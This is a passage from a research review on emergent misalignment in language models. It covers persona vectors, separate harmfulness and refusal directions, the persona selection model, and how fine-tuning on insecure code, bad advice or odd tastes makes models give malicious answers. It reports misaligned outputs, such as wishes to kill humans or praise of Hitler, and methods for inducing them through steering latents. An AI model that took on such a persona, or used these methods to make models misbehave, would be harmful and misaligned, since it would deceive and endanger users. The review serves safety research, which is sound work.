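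On the character account, this is because the model already represents a bad adviser, and training only has to make that representation more active. But a rule such as "give bad advice" is also simpler than "give bad advice if the subject is money", which adds a condition. Training could favour the simpler rule even in a model with no representation of people.

Misalignment could also spread because different subjects use the same computations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this on a synthetic dataset in which each task appears in five domains. When a model was trained to misbehave in one domain, the misbehaviour spread further to the others on tasks the model had originally learned well. This correlation comes from only six tasks. One possible explanation is that well-learned tasks rely on computations that the domains share, while poorly learned tasks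 rely more on computations specific to each domain.

Nadaf cites a 2025 finding by Arturi and colleagues that training on different narrow tasks also changes models' weights along overlapping low-rank subspaces, meaning that many of the changes lie along a small number of common directions. In three misaligned fine-tunes, Nadaf found that the weight changes were about a hundred times as concentrated in a small shared set of directions as expected by chance. But Nadaf calculated these directions from the same fine-tunes and did not repeat the calculation for models trained on harmless data, so some of the overlap could come from learning to answer in a similar format.

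Nadaf interprets these shared weight directions and the shared activation direction as two views of one mechanism, but has not measured how closely they are related, and blocking weight changes along the activation subspace did not reduce misalignment.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found at least two parts to what seems like a single trait, something like caution, in a model that refuses dangerous requests. They could change each part separately.

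The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the first point, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful one. At the second, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. This gave one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal.

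Steering models along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made them refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its representation of harmfulness largely unchanged.

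Later work supports the separation, but the details vary by model and layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. But only two of the four models it covers appear to base refusal specifically on harmfulness. A third responds to moral content more broadly, and the fourth is unclear. *HARC* (2026) finds that the similarity between the directions varies by layer, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers.

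A study that counted only refusals would treat recognising harm and refusing to help as one trait. Other traits that rise together in behavioural profiles could also be separate. The separation between recognising harm and refusing also helps explain how models trained on insecure code can give harmful answers to innocent questions and still refuse most harmful requests.

This arrangement resembles the mixed account, since one representation provides information and another mechanism acts on it. But harmfulness is a property of the request, so this example doesn't show that a character can play the same role.

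### Persona vectors as gateways

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin give the clearest version so far of the mixed account. They suggest that persona vectors are gateways, meaning single directions that control which of a model's many circuits are active. One circuit might produce medical advice and another political opinions, and a shift along the "evil" direction would switch both to harmful versions that the model already contains.

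Beckmann and Butlin argue mainly that narrow training provides no opportunity for these circuits to form. They describe a model that Dunefsky and Cohan fine-tuned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler. Because the training included nothing about dinner guests, Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the path to this answer must already have existed and that fine-tuning only made it accessible.

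The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a character controls access, because a general preference for shocking answers would also produce the name.

Beckmann and Butlin also cite work on steering, which has its largest effect in a narrow band of middle layers and almost none in late layers, as one would expect if the model has to set the persona before selecting a circuit. They also cite the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found, which predicts what the current character prefers. If characters share such a direction, they may share most of their circuits too. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model with limited capacity can represent more characters by reusing circuits and keeping only a few directions for the differences.

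In a small experiment of their own, Beckmann and Butlin tested how a character persists through a conversation. For each earlier token, a model stores information that its attention heads can look up later. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. They then shifted the stored information for the model's own earlier words, and only those, towards the Assistant. When they asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited version always called itself a "language model". Attention heads therefore seem to carry part of the character forward from what the model has already written. This result is preliminary and comes from one conversation.

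Other results make the timing less certain. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found a persona direction that affects whether models refuse, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. It acts in fairly late layers, after the model has computed the refusal signal. This fits the idea that a persona controls other mechanisms, but here the persona seems to control whether the model expresses a decision it has already made, not which circuit makes the decision.

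A gateway should also affect behaviour in most contexts, but misalignment is uneven across them. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20 to 50% of the variance in a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from how the model represented each test question before fine-tuning. The gateway's position therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the hypothesis could still be right, because some of the circuits behind the gateway could be weaker than others.

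Beckmann and Butlin say that their broader view of personas would gain support if researchers found that more internal states change with the persona, and lose support if those states turned out not to. A more direct test of the gateway hypothesis would be to take a misaligned model and restore the original weights in every layer after the one where the persona direction appears. If fine-tuning only opened a gateway, the model should still give misaligned answers. If the misalignment disappeared, it must depend on changes that fine-tuning made to those later layers. Nadaf's injection experiment favours the hypothesis, because it made a model with no bad training give misaligned answers. But ablating the same subspace after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment, so training may also have created routes that bypass the gateway.

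A second test would trace, trait by trait, the components that read the direction. None of these experiments has done this. Suppose researchers found the components that turn a shift along the "evil" direction into deception, and restored their outputs to normal. If the gateway hypothesis is right, the model should stop deceiving people but continue to insult them. The deception components should also be active when an ordinary model writes a liar's dialogue for a play. If the insults disappeared too, deception and rudeness would depend on a common mechanism, as the simplest character account predicts. If the two traits instead depended on different directions that training happened to strengthen together, the gateway hypothesis would be wrong.

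## Whether the representations come from human text

If fine-tuning only brings out behaviour that a model already contains, the model must have learned that behaviour earlier, most likely in pretraining. According to the character account, it learned the behaviour from text about people. Researchers have recently begun to test this by tracking trait directions through pretraining and by searching web text for passages that activate persona features.

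### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, a base model writes about Linda, who asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. He gives her a lukewarm one. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

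The persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would probably have given the answer become more likely, and the others become less likely. This is roughly Bayes' rule:

P(character | question, answer) ∝ P(answer | question, character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 1% to it being a saboteur. The careful programmer writes insecure code 2% of the time and the saboteur 50%. The probability of a saboteur rises to about 20% after one insecure answer and about 86% after two. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the probabilities would stay the same. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why models trained on requested insecure code stay mostly aligned.

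They also use the theory to explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The model may have inferred that the Assistant is a person from that period. However, a model that had learned only what old books are like would also link the bird names to the 38 states, because both appear in those books.

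Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does, or that it is the same in every context. They suggest that when a chatbot makes a mistake no person would make, such as miscounting the letters in a word, the model is playing the character badly. These allowances are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute from a chatbot's behaviour.

Its predictions about base models are easier to test. A base model should already represent traits such as malice, and the same representations should control the finished Assistant. Changing the characters in the pretraining text should also change the Assistant.

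Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, and in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. They warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

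Post-training seems to do more than determine which character speaks in the Assistant's turn, though. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a task the model prefers and one it dislikes. In one version, the model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, even though it was writing as the user. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 versions.

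### Persona vectors during pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when the directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) first appear. They used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, copies of the model that its developers saved during pretraining.

The usual method for extracting a persona vector doesn't work on base models, because they haven't learned to follow instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They then filtered the continuations and took the difference between the average activations, as in the usual method.

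To compare checkpoints fairly, they scaled the steering to the size of each model's activations:

h' = h + cμ(v / ‖v‖)

Here μ is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer, so c = 0.2 would add a vector one fifth of that length.

Researchers could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints wrote incoherent text or failed to show the trait, so the representations may have formed sooner. The evil vector reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, which is a small part of the run but about as much text as 100,000 novels.

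The traits became steerable at different points in training. Humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining, perhaps because it requires more skill with language. A checkpoint's ability to write in character poorly predicted how well its vectors steered. Some vectors from checkpoints that seldom produced the trait when prompted worked as well as those from later checkpoints.

Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, though later ones generally had a larger effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these directions come from pretraining and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

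However, the early and late vectors are quite different. At the first checkpoint where extraction worked, the cosine with the final vector was about 0.3, so only about 9% of the early vector's squared length lay along the final one. The cosine rose steadily through pretraining, with most of the change early on. The kinds of evil in the model's continuations also changed, and sadism became more common.

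Another of their experiments shows why successful steering doesn't prove that two vectors represent the same thing. They extracted the evil vector from the final base model three times, once from descriptions of Alex, once from dialogues and once from short stories. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were all below 0.5, but each vector made the model more evil, by a modest 10 to 13 points out of 100 on average across the three kinds of text. Several rather different directions can therefore make a model write more malicious text, and a vector from early pretraining may be one of many that work.

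The post-training results are more informative about whether traits move together. OLMo's developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The imitation stage made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness but easier to steer towards evil. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce mainly during DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

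If post-training simply replaced a nasty character with a pleasant one, evil and impoliteness should both have become harder to induce. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil seemed to increase at the imitation stage because vectors are easier to extract from chat models. But it also increased when they used vectors from the base model, so that can't fully explain the increase. The change of test could also have contributed, because they tested the base model on sentences about Alex and the chat models in conversation.

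The researchers did not directly test whether traits move together. They report how far each vector changed its own trait, but not whether the evil vector also made the model ruder or more sycophantic. Their closest evidence is a two-dimensional map of the vectors, on which evil and impoliteness follow parallel paths through pretraining. The researchers suggest that these two representations may be intertwined.

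The prompts could also have caused this overlap between traits. In one description, the evil Alex chooses his words to wound, which is close to rudeness. As with other persona vectors, Moskvoretskii and colleagues may have built in some of the overlap through their character descriptions. Steering with each vector at every checkpoint, and scoring all four traits each time, would show when the couplings appear.

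The main findings held in Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data. Vectors extracted from its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already worked. The most important exception was the trait evil, whose vectors had almost no effect on the finished chat model when they were extracted before 13 trillion tokens, a point most of the way through pretraining.

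### From persona features to web documents

Finding a direction early doesn't show which text produced it. To investigate this, Vetter and colleagues found SAE latents that cause misalignment, then searched for web pages that activate them.

Vetter and colleagues first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. After training, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. For comparison, they trained the same models on good answers about the same subjects, and ranked the latents by how much more active they were after training on the bad answers than on the good ones. This is better than comparing a misaligned model with the original, because changes that come from training on medicine in general cancel out. Most of the top-ranked latents still had no obvious connection to misalignment, so the researchers read the descriptions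 of the top 200 for each subject and picked out those related to jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm and similar themes. They also included some latents that had become less active, such as those for refusal and empathy.

They then steered the well-behaved models with the chosen latents. One fifth of these caused misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

| Model | Latents chosen | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers when steered with it |
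|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

The strongest latent in Gemma 3 caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning, which produced a rate of at most 35%. It activates on attempts to make a chatbot "uncensored" or "evil", much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. In three models, Vetter and colleagues also tested random latents from the same top-200 lists. These produced average misalignment rates of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents.

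These latents don't all seem to represent the same villain. In response to the same prompt, one latent in Gemma 2 produced a demand that everyone worship the model, another produced rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced the language of a mass movement. Steering against the latents that caused the most misalignment didn't always restore good behaviour in the fine-tuned models. A latent that can cause misalignment is therefore not necessarily the reason a particular model became misaligned.

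Next, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of these latents. The documents came from an open pretraining collection and were spread equally over 24 topics. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the four models were trained on, but it probably included similar web pages.

The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. Sarcasm latents were most active on mocking or cynical writing about many subjects. Many of the documents were blog posts and opinion pieces on politics or morality.

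This shows what the latents respond to, but the model may have learned them from something else. The villains fit the character account well, while the sarcastic documents fit it less well because they share only a tone, which many kinds of people use.

### When villains on the web don't make a villain

If the models learned their bad characters from these documents, further training on the same documents might make the models show those characters. Vetter and colleagues tested this with documents for three of the latents. They had one language model write a user question to match each document and another tidy the document while preserving its content, tone and meaning. They then fine-tuned the models to answer each question with the tidied document.

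This did not produce coherent misalignment. The models either stayed well behaved or began to write nonsense. But they did become misaligned when trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents only as inspiration. The table compares runs at the same learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets where Vetter and colleagues report it in their main results.

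| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied human-written documents | 2.3% (73.3%) | 4.6% (32.1%) |
| Synthetic answers based on them | 6.3% (16.3%) | 10.4% (9.6%) |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Synthetic answers based on random pages had a smaller effect (last row), so the content of the documents matters. The latent itself mattered less, since Gemma 2 became just as misaligned when its synthetic answers came from documents that activated the latent in Gemma 3.

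The human-written documents may have had more effect than it appears from the table, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, about 9% of Gemma 2's were misaligned after training on the documents and about 7% after training on the synthetic answers. But it is hard to identify a character in a model whose answers are mostly incoherent. When Vetter and colleagues trained Gemma 2 more gently on half as many documents, 91% of its answers were coherent and only 0.4% were misaligned.

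Fine-tuning on the original, unedited web pages raised the activity of the matching latent in 21 of 23 cases but did not produce the behaviour.

One possible explanation is the format. Even after tidying, a blog post isn't much like an answer to a question, so the model may treat it as a different kind of writing. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, for example by turning advice about blood donation into code that checks whether someone is eligible. They also rewrote insecure code as ordinary advice. Changing the format without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across their models and datasets.

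Another possibility is that text written by a language model is easier for other models to learn from. Human writing may require larger changes to the weights, which could damage the model before any character appears. This would fit the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models trained on human-written wrong answers became misaligned mostly when they had also become incoherent.

A result from Zhang and colleagues makes it less likely that emergent misalignment requires machine phrasing. They trained models on human answers from a chemistry question-and-answer site, using either the most popular or the least popular answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. Vetter and colleagues had believed that nobody had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written text. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhang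 and colleagues mostly analyse average scores instead of counting answers that are both coherent and misaligned. It is also unclear why popular chemistry answers would suggest a bad character.

Vetter and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which fine-tuning binds a character from pretraining to the Assistant role. A cruel answer to a user's question is evidence that the Assistant is a villain, while a fan page about a villain only adds information about that character. This fits the persona selection model, in which the effect of training on an answer depends on what kind of Assistant would give it.

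Researchers could test these explanations against each other. They could ask people to write harmful answers from scratch, which would separate the effect of the format from the effect of machine phrasing. To test the binding explanation, they could use the same cruel sentences twice, once as the Assistant's own reply and once as the words of a villain in a story the Assistant tells. If that explanation is right, only the first version should make the model cruel elsewhere.

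### Predicting misalignment before fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues could partly predict, before fine-tuning, which questions would bring out misalignment. They measured only the size of activations along 150 random directions, in both base and chat models from the Qwen2.5 family.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, activations from the base model predicted 41% to 48% of the variance between questions in how likely they were to bring out misalignment. Activations from the chat model did about as well, predicting 39% to 52%. For a model trained on insecure code, the base model's activations predicted 27% to 32% and the chat model's predicted 22% to 38%. Whatever causes these differences between questions therefore seems to exist largely before post-training.

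But it could be something about the question rather than a character. The activations come only from the question, and even random directions preserve a lot of information about the question's subject and wording. Some questions also leave more room for a harmful answer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a language model rated how much room each question left before it saw any answers, and questions with higher ratings brought out more misalignment after fine-tuning.

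Li and colleagues made similar predictions with a simpler measure, the distance between a question and the training data:

distance = 1 − cos(a, m)

where a is the activation for the question and m is the average activation for the training questions, both taken before fine-tuning. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73. This probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that gave the best results.

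Li and colleagues then compared misaligned models with models instructed to be evil. For four models trained on insecure code, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75. With an evil instruction instead of the training, it averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona.

The result is evidence against the idea that a bad character takes over on every question. It is less of a problem for the persona selection model, in which context helps select the character, so a question that resembles the training data could bring out the bad character more strongly. But a model with no characters would also give similar answers to similar questions, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

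### Early representations, human text and human characters

There is good evidence that trait directions are present early, at least for a few traits in two models, so post-training is unlikely to create these directions from nothing. This evidence doesn't show that the links between traits appear equally early, because nobody has measured those links over the course of pretraining.

The models probably also learned these directions from human text, because it makes up most of their pretraining data. The web documents add some support, although they show only a correlation. Tice and colleagues provide stronger evidence that pretraining text shapes the finished assistant, because they changed the text and measured the result. However, they changed how the text described AI systems, which are only one kind of character.

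It is much less certain that the models learned the links between traits from human characters. Bad traits can also appear together because of a text's tone, genre or subject, and a model could learn these links from whole documents without keeping track of which person has which traits.

Misbehaviour can spread from one domain to others even in a model trained on no human text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* uses a synthetic dataset of artificial token sequences, where misbehaving means giving the second of two valid answers, such as the first item in a sequence instead of the last. A small model trained only on these sequences spread this habit across domains.

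The pretraining data affected how far this spread. For the hardest task, the increase in other domains was about 7% when the second kind of answer made up 32.5% of the pretraining data, and about 15% when it made up all of the data. For the easiest task, the increase was between 15% and 18% at every proportion.

This shows that a narrow change can spread without human text or characters. But here the same behaviour spreads from one domain to another, whereas in trait coupling one behaviour brings a different one with it. The model also has no equivalent of a person who is both rude and dishonest.

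To test whether traits move together because of the characters in human text, researchers would have to control which characters have which traits in the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues suggest adding or removing documents like the ones they found, but they could not afford to do this. Removing stories about villains would also remove a lot of cruel, sarcastic and dishonest language, so any change in the model could come from the missing language rather than the missing villains.

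A better experiment would train two models on stories that contain the same amounts of rudeness and lying. In one set, the rude characters would also be the liars. In the other, each story would still contain both behaviours, but the rude characters would be honest and the polite ones would lie. Researchers would then fine-tune both models to be rude and measure how often they lie.

If models learn couplings between traits from characters, only the first model should lie more, whereas both should if models learn them from behaviours that appear in the same text. Hahm and colleagues' experiment with Ducky, the rubber duck who discourages friendships, came close to this test, but it started with models already trained on a great deal of text about people.

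The full experiment might not require a complete pretraining run. In OLMo-3-7B, the evil direction was usable after about 12 billion tokens, so training a model on a similar amount of controlled text might be enough for a first test with simple traits.

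## Explanations that need no character, and couplings people do not show

A model could link traits without representing people. Its features might interfere with each other, fine-tuning might undo earlier safety training, or training might go on too long. Fine-tuning might also make the model worse at telling characters apart, and this loss could cause bad behaviour without the model selecting a bad character. Each of these explanations has some evidence. A few couplings also seem to have no counterpart in people, and these challenge the character account most directly.

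### Features packed close together

A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Nadaf reports that Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment as spillover, in which training that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours, and features become neighbours by appearing together in pretraining text. According to Vetter and colleagues, the main finding is that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause misalignment if its SAE features lie close to toxic ones.

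Nadaf objects that Minegishi and colleagues offer the spillover as an intuition and measured no gradients. The explanation is also more compatible with the character account than it seems. If insecure code and cruelty are close together in the model's representations because the same kinds of people produce both, the geometry could be how the model stores what it has learned about those people.

### Undoing safety training

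According to the erosion account, post-training trained the model to suppress many bad behaviours together, and fine-tuning weakens that suppression. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the chat version, before and after the chat version was fine-tuned on insecure code. The original chat model assigned a low probability to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the base and fine-tuned models both assigned it a much higher probability, at similar levels. The chat model favoured words such as "help" to follow "I wish I could", while the other two spread their predictions over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

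Giordani then looked for the directions along which post-training had most changed the model's activations. The second most important direction for insecure code closely matched the most important one for toxic answers. If one mechanism suppresses both, weakening it for code would also make toxic answers more likely, and the two traits would be coupled even if the model had no bad character.

Giordani did not test this by intervening on the shared direction. The misaligned model's activations drifted back towards the base model's in the deeper layers, but Giordani did not compare them with those of a model trained on secure code. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, models trained on secure code drifted back just as far without becoming misaligned.

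Another of Giordani's results is hard to explain by erosion alone. Training on the same insecure code moved the weights in different directions depending on whether the user had asked for the code for educational purposes.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how even harmless fine-tuning could erode safety. The first training steps may avoid the directions in weight space that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss bends the path towards them. A toy example is a model with two weights, x and y, where y matters for safety and the loss is xy − x. The gradient is (y − 1, x). At (0, 0) this is (−1, 0), so a step of size 0.1 changes only x and leads to (0.1, 0). The gradient there is (−1, 0.1), so the next step leads to (0.2, −0.01), which changes y as well.

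This could explain why fine-tuning on mathematics problems can weaken a model's safeguards, but not why training on bad answers caused so much more misalignment in EMERGE than training on good answers to the same questions.

The best evidence against the erosion account is Nadaf's injection experiment, which made a model misaligned without any fine-tuning that could have eroded its safety training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the original experiments, Evans (2025) also reports the effect in models not yet trained on human preferences, though those models could still have lost something learned earlier in post-training. Erosion should also make models comply with harmful requests, but Rao and colleagues tested models that gave harmful answers to innocent questions and found no strong sign of this on StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreaking test.

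### Training for too long

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

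Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions in both runs. Three other models were significantly more misaligned in one of their two runs. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. In five of them, stopping at that point would have kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI doesn't give customers access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

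These results are useful to developers because they show when misalignment appears, but they don't explain why it takes the form it does. Too much training on insecure code might make a model put security flaws in every program, but it is harder to see why that training would make it produce fantasies about shooting people.

"Overtrained" is also slightly misleading, since the models saw each example only once. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint was at step 8, after about 1,000 of the 5,400 examples. The internal change may have begun earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if they found no significant difference in behaviour, but Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent can become more active before a model's answers change.

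Training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models. The misalignment appeared at 38.6% progress on average, compared with 93% for code, and stopping training early never prevented it while keeping 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is too close to the harms that their test measures.

Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the code-trained models TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and these results are more informative about trait coupling. Of the fifteen runs that became worse on truthfulness or general alignment, only five became worse on both. Truthfulness fell as the models learned to write insecure code (average correlation 0.62), but general alignment was almost uncorrelated with learning the task (0.07).

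If a single bad character had taken over, the model should have become less truthful and more violent together. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest instead that training spreads first to the behaviours closest in meaning to the task. Hidden security flaws are a kind of deception, so truthfulness would suffer before the model became violent. This order fits spillover between neighbouring features quite well. The two effects are probably less separate than the counts imply, because a run could narrowly miss significance on one of the two tests.

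They also found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, which they consider consistent with erosion. But a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points, and at least two of the three models that became misaligned in only one run were base models, which had no post-training to erode.

### Losing the ability to keep characters apart

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to distinguish characters and play them consistently. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models play 100 characters. As each character, the models rated 30 items about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

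After training on insecure code, 73% of GPT-4o's ratings were 0 or 5, compared with 48% after secure code and 19% before fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente summarised the ratings with two measures:

S = average over items of the standard deviation between characters' mean ratings

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated ratings)

A high S means different characters give different answers, and a high R means the same character gives the same answer each time. The table shows changes from the original models.

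| Measure | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| R, average of four models | −60% | −75% |
| S, GPT-4o on a Big Five questionnaire | +1% | +88% |
| R, GPT-4o on a Big Five questionnaire | −57% | −77% |
| Effective dimensions of 1,000 characters, final layer of Qwen3-235B | about −3.5% | −10.5% |

The last row is the participation ratio, the measure that Domingues and colleagues used for EMERGE profiles. Moving every character the same distance towards a villain would not change it, so its fall can't come from such a shift. But the effect is mostly in the final layers. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure and secure versions differed by only about half a percentage point. Costa and Vicente also trained just one model per condition.

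When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. The misaligned models, which were trained on insecure code and answered without a role, mostly gave high ratings to all five areas of morality, including those two. This counts against the idea that they have adopted a character who openly despises kindness, although a manipulative character would also claim to value it.

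General incompetence doesn't seem to explain the ratings. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts at a simple number-lookup task. However, fine-tuning on secure code caused most of the loss of consistency, so much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning also reduced one Qwen model's coherence score on open-ended answers from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100.

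The rise in S also fits poorly with the idea of collapse. If a model could no longer distinguish its characters, their answers should become more alike, but they became more different. Costa and Vicente attribute this to the characters becoming cruder, with all-or-nothing opinions. A general tendency toward extreme ratings would also raise S, without making the characters any cruder.

Even if the collapse is real, it doesn't explain why the resulting behaviour is malicious. Costa and Vicente suggest that the model's concepts of an assistant and of bad behaviour start to blend, and accept that training may also select a darker character. They propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the model still became malicious, selection could happen without collapse.

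### Response length and an unreliable warning sign

Rao and colleagues question how robust some of the evidence is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment caused by the first round, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

GPT-4o wrote the safe answers for this experiment, and they were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the two sets, risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that the apparently rapid realignment was largely an effect of response length.

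They also tested a possible internal warning sign from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. If v_t is the vector of adapter weights at training step t, one can measure whether training is changing course with

cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t)

This value is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they turn back. It jumped at about step 200 in the first round of risky advice. The jump didn't coincide with a change in misalignment or recur in later rounds.

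Nadaf replies that the length problem was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated, not in the datasets of the work they criticise. Matching the lengths removed the immunity but not the misalignment, and safe training still reduced the misalignment rate. If anything, this makes misalignment look more persistent. Nadaf also notes that the warning sign describes only the path of the adapter's weights, and Rao and colleagues did not intervene on any internal representation.

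This is a good defence of experiments that ablate or inject a direction and compare it with a random one. It is weaker for comparisons between models trained on different datasets, because the datasets may differ in length or style as well as content. Nadaf accepts that the criticism applies to one of the paper's comparisons, and for that comparison relies on a harmless dataset with the same number of tokens and subjects.

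### Unpopular tastes

Some traits go together in models even though we wouldn't expect them to in people. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other subjects, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. None of the training answers was harmful, but 15.9% of the fine-tuned model's responses to the usual test questions were misaligned.

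Popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular ones still caused it when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length. Results were similar in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Woodruff got the idea after noticing that models misaligned by medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking tend to prefer unpopular art and music. The coupling therefore seems to work in both directions.

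People who like strange music aren't known for wanting to hurt anyone. But someone who praises out-of-tune recorders may be trying to provoke a reaction, and a provocateur might also name Hitler as an ideal dinner guest. A reader of Woodruff's post suggested tests of this idea. One is to have the model express its unpopular tastes with embarrassment, which a provocateur wouldn't do. Another is to have it praise Taylor Swift in a doom metal forum, where praising a popular artist would be provocative.

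Preferences can point to a character. The podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment in which Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. Together the facts matched Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. This supports the character account more strongly than Woodruff's case does, because a list of unpopular tastes doesn't describe any particular person.

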